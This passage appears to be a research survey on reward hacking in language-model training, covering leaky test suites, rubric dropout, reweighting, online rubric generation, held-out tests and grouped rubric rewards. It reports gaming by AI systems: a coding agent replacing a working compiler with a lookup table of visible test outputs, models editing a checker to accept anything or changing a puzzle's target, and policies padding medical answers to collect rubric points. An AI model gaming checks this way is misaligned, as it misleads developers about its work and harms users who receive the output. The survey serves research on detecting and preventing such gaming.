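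A test suite runs the code, so a program cannot pass by claiming to be correct or by mentioning the right topic. An incorrect program can still pass if the tests are too weak. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied this with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, by comparing training on those tests with training on roughly a hundred generated tests per exercise. A weak suite accepts the same incorrect program every time, so in principle a policy could learn to write programs like that.

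Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged, and that false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. They conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Exploiting a gap in one exercise's tests usually doesn't help the policy on other exercises, but adding a disclaimer or claiming that an answer is complete can earn points on thousands of prompts.

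Test suites also leave out much of what developers want from code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers. Because METR studied only finished patches, the result shows that the tests missed these faults but does not show whether training on the tests made the code worse.

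Hidden tests would not have caught these faults either. But once a policy passes every test, adding more code does not raise its reward, and quality that the tests do not measure has no effect. A response graded against 30 criteria usually misses some points, and another paragraph may earn them. Omissions from a rubric are therefore more dangerous, because padding that the rubric fails to penalize can raise the reward.

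## Experiments that change which criteria the policy sees or is scored on

A direct test of hiding the rubric would train two otherwise identical policies, one with the rubric in its prompt and one without, and score both on criteria left out of both rewards. In the closest comparison, a policy saw parts of its rubric only early in training. Other experiments keep the rubric out of the prompt and change the reward instead, by dropping criteria at random, reweighting them or writing new ones during training.

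### Showing the criteria early in training

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, put criteria in the policy's prompt for a reason that has nothing to do with secrecy. A policy cannot learn from a good answer that it never writes, so they used the criteria as hints. Their method, RuscaRL, gives each answer in a group a different amount of help. In a group of eight, the first answer gets the whole rubric, the last gets none, and the others get random selections of decreasing size. The help also fades. At a fraction $t$ of the way through training, answer $i$ in a group of $G$ gets this share of the criteria:

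$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}}\times\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

The first factor falls from 0.99 at 16% of training to 0.5 at 20% and less than 0.01 at 24%, so the policy sees only the question for the last three-quarters of training. Even in the early phase, each update makes an answer more probable given the question alone, so the policy learns to produce the answers it first wrote with hints when the hints are absent.

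Zhou and colleagues compared RuscaRL with standard training and with a version that showed the policy the whole rubric throughout training. The table gives scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Criteria in the training prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| None (standard training) | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| All, throughout | 36.8 | 21.7 |
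| Some, early only (RuscaRL) | 56.4 | 46.3 |

Showing the policy the rubric throughout training worked much worse than never showing it. The policy may have come to depend on a checklist that was missing at test time, so the gap isn't clear support for secrecy. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam that needs no rubric, the instruct model scored lower when it always saw the rubric than after standard training (57.9 against 62.3), but the base model scored higher (60.3 against 48.2).

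The always-shown version imitates a method from *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which improved results on reasoning benchmarks by describing the reward in the prompt. Describing how a puzzle is scored need not reveal the solution, but a medical rubric often states much of the answer.

HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics are similar to the ones that supplied the reward, so a policy can score well on them and still answer badly in other ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, also scored its medical policies on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that never counted in the reward. On these criteria, Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after standard training and 26.7 after RuscaRL. Both methods raised its score on the prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Both policies also wrote nearly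 12,000 characters per answer, up from 3,000.

If keeping the criteria out of the prompt from the start gave much protection, standard training should have done better. It did not, which suggests that the policy can do this damage without ever reading the rubric. The evidence is not decisive. Each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.6, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of five points. If the researchers kept the original fading schedule, the two methods were also nearly identical for most of the run. Standard training did most of its damage in the first 50 of 300 steps, so scores from that stage would be more informative than the final ones.

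The reported set-ups also differ. Standard training used 64 prompts per step with eight answers each, and RuscaRL used 512 prompts with one answer each, although the 512 probably counts versions of the same prompt with different hints separately. More importantly, no policy in this comparison saw the rubric throughout training. A better experiment would include such a policy and test it with and without a rubric in its prompt, to separate dependence on the rubric from gaming it.

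### Scoring each step on part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, the method Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, never shows the policy any criteria. At each training step it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The judge checks each answer against the full rubric in a single call.
3. A random draw, seeded by the prompt's identifier and the step number, selects the criteria to drop. The main experiments dropped about 30% or 50%.
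4. Each answer's reward is its share of the weight of the remaining criteria.
5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

The method needs no extra calls to the judge, because it discards some verdicts only after the judge has given them all. In the warfarin example, at least three of the five criteria must remain, so the method can drop at most two. The table shows two possible draws.

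| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric: reward | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Full rubric: advantage | +0.46 | −0.70 | +1.39 | −1.16 |
| Without urgent care and plain language: reward | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Without urgent care and plain language: advantage | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Without ibuprofen and prolonged use: reward | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Without ibuprofen and prolonged use: advantage | −0.23 | −0.23 | +1.61 | −1.15 |

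The first draw removes C's lead over A. In the second, A's warning about ibuprofen adds nothing to its score, and training makes A slightly less likely.

All the answers in a group must share one draw of criteria, because GRPO only compares them with each other. Suppose A's draw kept the paracetamol, ibuprofen and plain-language criteria, while C's kept paracetamol, ibuprofen and prolonged use. A would score 12 out of 12 and C would score 10 out of 14, even though C meets every criterion that A meets and one more. With a shared draw, every answer's score is divided by the same total weight of remaining criteria. That total cancels when GRPO standardizes the rewards, so dividing by 14 or by 20 would give the same advantages.

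### What dropping criteria achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for science. Neither test shared any prompts or rubric criteria with the training data. GPT-4o-mini's score on these tests was the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was the reference score.

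Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The science policy's reference score peaked near step 200 and fell about 22 points by step 600. The next table gives average reference scores over steps 400 to 600, after both peaks.

| Policy size and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
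|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest policy, dropping half the criteria gained 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. The peak scores changed much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. Dropout mainly reduces the harm from training too long, but doesn't eliminate it. The science policy with half its criteria dropped still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The advantage over the ordinary policy remained when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the prompts.

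The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the 8B science policy with half its criteria dropped met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, against 41.9% without dropout. For criteria that require an example, the figures were 63.4% and 59.5%. In medicine, the gain was 12.7 points on criteria about adapting to the patient's context and 0.5 points on those about communication. Late in training, the answers from the policy without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science they all reached the length limit.

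The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than the 2.0-point medical gain at 8B. In science, all six dropout runs beat the policy of the same size trained without dropout, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

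The same problem affects the search for the best dropout rate, which used the 8B medical policy. Rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% gave averages of 28.7, 29.2, 28.5 and 30.1, all above the 28.2 without dropout. At 60% the average fell to 27.7. Yang and colleagues expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Their explanation is plausible, but one run scoring 0.5 points below the no-dropout average is weak evidence for it.

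### When a dropped criterion survives in another

Dropping a criterion changes little if another criterion rewards the same thing. In one RubricHub rubric, for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation), three of the 16 criteria reward explaining that the injury becomes much rarer after age 5. Dropping eight of the 16 at random removes all three only 10% of the time. Otherwise, the policy still earns some reward for making that point.

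Block Dropout groups similar criteria beforehand and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The researchers used a language model to turn the text of each criterion into a vector, then linked any two criteria whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria formed a block, but the researchers split any block that grew too large into single criteria. The three criteria about older children ended up in the same block. But a criterion giving the peak age as 2 to 3 years and a near-copy, which asks for the same figures in a separate sentence, ended up in different blocks. Similar wording is therefore an imperfect guide to which criteria reward the same behaviour.

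To estimate how much of a dropped criterion's signal survives in the remaining criteria, Yang and colleagues used the judge's verdicts on 16 answers to each of eight science prompts. For each dropped criterion, they found the remaining criterion whose verdicts correlated most closely with its own. They call the average of these correlations leakage. Among criteria that some answers met and others did not, leakage was 41% when criteria were dropped independently and 7% when they were dropped in blocks.

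The 7% is a best case. The researchers calculated it with blocks built from the verdicts themselves, grouping criteria whose verdicts correlated at 0.6 or more, so a large fall was almost guaranteed. The blocks used in training were based only on the criteria's wording. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two criteria are duplicates, since a generally good answer may meet both for different reasons.

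Hiding criteria offers less protection when the criteria are correlated, because training on the remaining criteria also pushes the policy's answers toward satisfying the dropped ones. The policy doesn't need to predict the dropped criteria from the prompt, which is the ability earlier experiments measured. On the eight science prompts, independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between answers to the same prompt. It would have removed half if the criteria had been uncorrelated.

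In training, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in both fields and at all three policy sizes. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the second run of each method, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and independent dropout 23.1. In the first runs, independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 against 25.1. Averaging both runs reduces the gain to about 0.9 points.

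### Reweighting towards informative criteria

Dropout ignores how useful each criterion is for training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which gives more weight during training to criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers and less to those that all the answers meet or all miss. In the warfarin example, it would favour the ibuprofen criterion, which two of the four answers meet, over the paracetamol criterion, which all four meet.

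In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, POW3R had a lower average reference score than ordinary training, 27.0 against 28.2, and trailed at every checkpoint they compared. The training judge also wrongly credited more criteria under POW3R, 42.2% against 40.4%. One explanation they offer is that the criteria on which answers currently differ may be the ones the policy is learning to game, so giving them extra weight speeds up the gaming.

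Tyagi and colleagues reported a more favourable result for POW3R. Across three models and two datasets, it beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Yazdani and colleagues also found it 0.9 points better on average. These studies measured rubric scores, whereas Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge on different kinds of prompts after long training. A method could raise the proxy score faster and still do worse in Yang and colleagues' test.

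The negative result also comes from only one run, and its version of POW3R lacked two features of the original. It could not balance weights within categories, because RubricHub does not sort criteria into categories, and it recalculated the weights from each group alone instead of smoothing them over time. Reweighting does not always encourage padding, either. Yazdani and colleagues adjusted the reward using estimates of how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad. Their best version beat ordinary training by 1.7 points, and its typical answer was shorter in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy.

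### Does rotation conceal criteria or add noise?

Rotation conceals less than it seems to. The policy never saw the criteria anyway, and a general criterion such as "well-organized" still counts on about half the prompts that contain it, so the policy can keep learning that satisfying such criteria raises the reward. But the 600 steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so most prompts were scored once. If the draw dropped a prompt-specific criterion that time, the criterion never affected the reward for its prompt.

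The alternative is that rotation works by adding noise, which Yang and colleagues suggest only as an intuition. Let $u_i$ be the number of points by which answer $i$ beats its group's average on the full rubric, and let $f$ be the probability of dropping each criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Yang and colleagues' calculation gives, for a random draw $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)]=(1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

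$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the share of the group that met it. Answer C in the warfarin example is 6 points above average: 3 from urgent care, 2.5 from ibuprofen and 0.5 from plain language. If half the criteria drop out, its expected lead is 3 points with a standard deviation of about 2.0. An answer that built the same 6-point lead from twelve half-point advantages would have the same expected lead but a standard deviation of only 0.9. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow a policy that relies on a single trick more than one whose answers are better across many criteria.

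That argument does not explain the results very well. Advice about urgent care is also a single heavily weighted item, and the formula treats it the same way as a trick. Each prompt also has its own draw, so much of the noise averages out within a step for a habit that earns points on every prompt. The noise should then interfere more with prompt-specific content than with stock phrases, but it was the content that improved. The amount of noise also cannot account for the reference scores of 30.1, 28.5 and 27.7, because the factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 50% and 0.24 at both 40% and 60%.

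Yang and colleagues also tested whether dropout only slows training and so delays the same decline. They compared policies at points where the training judge gave the same share of false credit. At a 40% share in medicine, the policy trained with half its criteria dropped had a reference score of 31.3, compared with 28.5 for the ordinary policy. At 35% in science, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8. This suggests that dropout leads to better answers and doesn't just slow the decline, though with one run per condition, Yang and colleagues call it supporting evidence.

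The experiments cover one family of models, two fields and one training algorithm, and a language model supplies the reference score. Two further runs would help separate the explanations. One would use the full rubric and add random noise of the same size to the rewards, so no criteria would be hidden. The other would drop the same half of each rubric throughout training, which hides criteria without rotating them.

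### Writing new criteria during training

Dropout can only sample from existing criteria. If no criterion penalizes padding, every draw will reward it. Some researchers therefore add criteria during training in response to what the policy writes.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add new criteria to a human-written rubric at each training step. They give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that explains why the test works. Before each update, their method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model finds differences that the rubric misses and turns them into criteria for that step, usually about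 eight after it removes duplicates.

They also show mathematically why this could help. The error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding missing criteria lowers the limit on the error. The result does not cover whether the policy can see the criteria.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 46.4% with fixed human rubrics to 55.0%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain part of the gain. Scores on held-out prompts, graded only with human-written criteria, rose by 2.2 points for general questions and 2.3 for expert ones. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4%. The new criteria were more specific, and some were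 aimed directly at gaming, such as one against listing too many items.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used renewed criteria to train *DR Tulu*, an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's answers and searches, then writes positive criteria that reward useful information the agent has just found and negative criteria that penalize bad habits that have appeared, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. A habit that gains points at one step can therefore lose points soon afterwards. Secrecy and dropout cannot add such a penalty if the rubric lacks one.

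Without the renewed criteria, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. The method also discards criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the most variation. POW3R favours much the same criteria, so a preference for variation may be less harmful when new penalties keep being added, though no experiment has separated the two effects.

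*DR Tulu* drew its initial criteria from web searches, which gave the judge facts that the policy might not have found. Using these criteria instead of ones that a model wrote without searching raised the average score from 55.6 to 56.7. The gain is small, but it fits the earlier argument that secrecy protects facts better than it protects topics, since a policy can more easily predict criteria that a model writes from the question alone.

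Renewing the criteria does not always help much. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on instruction-following tasks and added criteria aimed at its current weaknesses at the start of each of three passes through the prompts. The average score was 51.04, compared with 50.51 for fixed rubrics. Making the prompts harder whenever two answers were equally good raised it to 51.96. They suggest that answers to an easy prompt may not differ in any way that matters, which leaves a new criterion with nothing useful to reward. Updating the criteria only three times may also have been too slow to catch new habits, whereas the other two methods updated them at every step.

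## What held-out tests and rubrics reveal about overoptimization

Held-out tests and criteria measure the effects of optimization without changing the reward. In coding, a held-out test usually checks the same program on new inputs. A held-out criterion can check a quality that the reward never covered, so it can expose more damage, but its results are harder to interpret.

### Tests that combine features

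Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine features, for example in a query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates:

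$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The specification requires every combination in the held-out tests, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so a complete solution has no gap between its pass rates on the two sets. A program that does nothing also has no gap, so a small gap is a good sign only when both pass rates are high.

In the study, a search program repeatedly prompted an agent to improve its code, without any training. Two of the three search methods used the visible test results to choose which version to keep. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores.

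Larger programs also had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The trend is loose ($R^2 = 0.21$), so length does not reliably predict the gap on any one task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests.

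In the most extreme example, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted code that looked them up. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

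Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not pass information to each other. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, but it adds to the gap between visible and held-out results just as an exploit does. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that this gap is a difference in test outcomes, not a direct observation of hardcoding or tampering.

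Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, which suggests that the agents could do the work once the tests rewarded it. But it widened the gap by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others.

### Held-out tests compared with other detectors

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested how well held-out tests identify cheating. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard competition problems, with visible tests that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. They also checked whether the agents had changed the test files, and they used language models to judge the submitted code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

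Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

Even this success rate overstates how well the method works. Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct answers. On the other 145 problems, the held-out tests flagged nine solutions, only two of which were hacks. The number of failures might help distinguish hacks from honest solutions, because each flagged honest solution failed just one held-out test.

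Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out, because the tests covered the problem poorly. Some hardcoding attempts failed even the visible tests, so searching only programs that passed the visible tests would have missed those attempts.

The language-model judges did better. On problems with fair tests, GPT-4.1 made no known errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Reviewers looked mainly at solutions that some detector had flagged, so they may have missed hacks that no detector found. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done much worse on repairs to large projects. Held-out tests are cheaper to run, and misleading code comments cannot influence them.

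### Gaming or unfinished work

*Countdown-Code* cautions that a program that fails held-out tests may simply have a bug. Two of its examples would both fail such tests, but only the first copied the visible answers. In that example, a model had to write a function that adds up squares. Its code returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for 1, 4, 9, which were the two visible tests, and 0 for everything else. In the second example, another model had to work out how long a game character stays poisoned after several attacks. Its program used a sensible general method but mishandled overlapping attacks, which the visible tests did not include.

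The main environment in *Countdown-Code* avoids this ambiguity. The model gets several numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both its solution and the file that checks it. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate calculation, which doesn't affect the reward, tests whether the expression solves the original puzzle. If the check passes but the expression is wrong, the model has changed the puzzle or the check. One model that could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 changed the target to 175, which it could make.

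When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, before applying reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not cheated before, but after this training it cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by making the check accept anything. As cheating spread, the share of puzzles it really solved fell.

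No such exact calculation exists for ordinary programming problems, so the researchers had GPT-5-nano read each program and its tests and judge whether the program cheated. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, depending on the model and dataset (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of the datasets was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, training on the puzzles raised the share judged to be cheating from 4% to 41%.

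A customer who needs a working database cares that it fails 65% of realistic queries, whatever the reason. The objection matters more to a developer deciding what to change, because unfinished work may require further training or more informative tests, while special-casing requires a different reward.

If the work is only unfinished, the held-out score should stay flat or rise slowly as the visible score improves. A large fall means that optimization has discarded something that worked, as when the search replaced a compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests with one that passed none.

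### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar fall in medical answers, using two kinds of criteria from HealthBench. For that benchmark, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They check broad matters such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

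The researchers call the score on the conversation-specific criteria "coverage" and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". In the comparison with RuscaRL, ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage by about five points and cut its appropriateness by more than half. Coverage also rose in an 8-billion-parameter model, while appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Both sets of criteria were technically held out, because the rewards came from RubricHub. But HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria resemble the training criteria, and a developer who checked only those would have concluded that training had worked. Physicians wrote both sets, so the contrast is not between human-written and machine-written criteria.

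One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." One consensus criterion requires the answer to recommend care with suitable urgency and not bury the referral in text. The other requires it to either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely situations. The trained policy's answer ran to 10,890 characters and met neither criterion.

### Why the same judge gave both scores

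Two held-out curves can separate because the judges differ or because the criteria differ. Yang and colleagues gave two judges the same rubrics, so the gap between their curves reflects differences in judging. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores, and they moved in opposite directions. This suggests that the gap comes from what the criteria check, since a judge that was harsh, or became harsher as answers grew longer, should have lowered both scores.

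The comparison between coverage and appropriateness is imperfect because their averages come from different but overlapping sets of 4,138 and 3,140 conversations, and because a judge can apply one kind of criterion better than another. The direction of the changes is better established than their size. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, gave a 17.7-point gain in coverage and an 8.2-point loss in appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a 5.5-point gain and a 28.1-point loss. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, recorded a large fall in appropriateness, from 33.7 to 14.4, and judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

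### The search for a cause

The trained policy's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's, so length was the obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested it and several others by changing one part of the training at a time. The table gives the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with trained-model results averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
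|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with important criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
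| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The last row is stronger evidence that length doesn't explain the whole loss, because that policy wrote almost as much as the ordinary one but scored ten points higher. Length may still explain part of the loss, since among the policies trained with reinforcement learning, only those that wrote fewer than 5,000 characters stayed within about six points of the untrained model.

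The data alone did not cause the fall. When the researchers trained the model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers were the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection by rubric did no visible harm. Repeated optimization against the rubric selects for high scores much more strongly.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Weak penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A strong penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but the policy kept only 1.8 points of its coverage gain. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by preventing learning.

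Reweighting the criteria also failed. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate items, and turned criteria that called for needless tests into penalties, but appropriateness ended at 25.3.

### Easy points and missed decisions

That left the weighted sum, which is still the default according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Each criterion an answer meets adds a fixed amount to the reward, regardless of how hard it is to meet or what else the answer gets wrong. A policy that misjudges whether a patient needs emergency care can make up the lost points with advice about rest, fluids and follow-up.

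The proposed remedy, ProRubric, is the all-or-nothing grouping described earlier, with two to five groups per rubric. Its reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a desired criterion or avoids a penalized fault, and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes the product zero. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict for the whole description.

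The warfarin rubric could have three groups: the choice of painkiller (paracetamol, and the warning against ibuprofen and aspirin), the dangers to watch for (urgent care and prolonged use), and plain language. The four invented answers would then score as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Grouped | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Answer B recommends paracetamol but omits the warning, so it loses all credit for the choice of painkiller. Adding the warning would now raise its reward by 0.50, compared with 0.25 under the sum. But C no longer scores higher than A, because C's advice about urgent care earns no credit without a mention of prolonged use. Grouping can therefore remove useful differences between the rewards for different answers. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of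 answers they sampled received identical rewards and so provided no training signal for the policy.

ProRubric raised coverage from 32.1 to 35.0 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, recovering 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training had lost. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points, which is the clearest evidence that the method of combining criteria matters.

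The recovery is partial because the group scores are still added together. In one training example, about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group on recognizing an emergency carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails it completely can still earn about three-quarters of the reward. A longer answer can still complete more groups, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

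The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. Partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did a single overall rating of the answer, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. An overall rating changes more than how scores are combined, because it also lets the judge mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions.

The choice of criteria also matters. The researchers added one criterion to the ordinary sum, requiring an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. Ryu and colleagues gained little from adding general criteria to every rubric, but this criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which may explain the difference. It also measures nearly the same things as the held-out criteria, so improvement on them is less surprising. Adding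 this criterion to ProRubric gave a score of 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

The claim about aggregation concerns training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) used rubrics only to evaluate answers. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from changing how to weight and combine the verdicts. The two findings are compatible because a weakness in the aggregation formula does more harm when a policy can exploit it over hundreds of updates.

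### New inputs and different qualities

A held-out test normally checks whether a program does the same job on inputs the agent has not seen, so a correct program passes both the visible and held-out tests. But nobody has shown that any answer can meet every criterion behind both medical scores. A gap between those scores therefore means little by itself, and only changes in the scores are informative.

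Code can also fail in ways that nobody tested during development. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision using a standard suite of more than 900 valid C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, but it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that gives three arguments to a function that takes two, and this caused nearly all its failures. The rules of C establish that this is a fault, but there are no comparable rules for how many useful facts justify making a medical answer harder to follow.

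Ordinary rubric rewards made answers less direct, but this was not an unavoidable result of covering more points. The imitation experiment produced a model that scored higher than the untrained one on appropriateness and about nine points higher on HealthBench.

In science, the result depends more on which quality is judged. HealthBench's consensus criteria cover only medicine, so the researchers scored the appropriateness of answers in four fields, checking whether they dealt with the main request first, suited the context, avoided needless material and marked uncertainty. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and rose by 16.0 in writing. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whole science answers without a rubric, it chose the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 comparisons. It rated these answers more complete, though almost none passed its separate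 check for needless material. GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answers. Readers can thus disagree about whether a fall on the held-out criteria makes an answer worse or is an acceptable trade.

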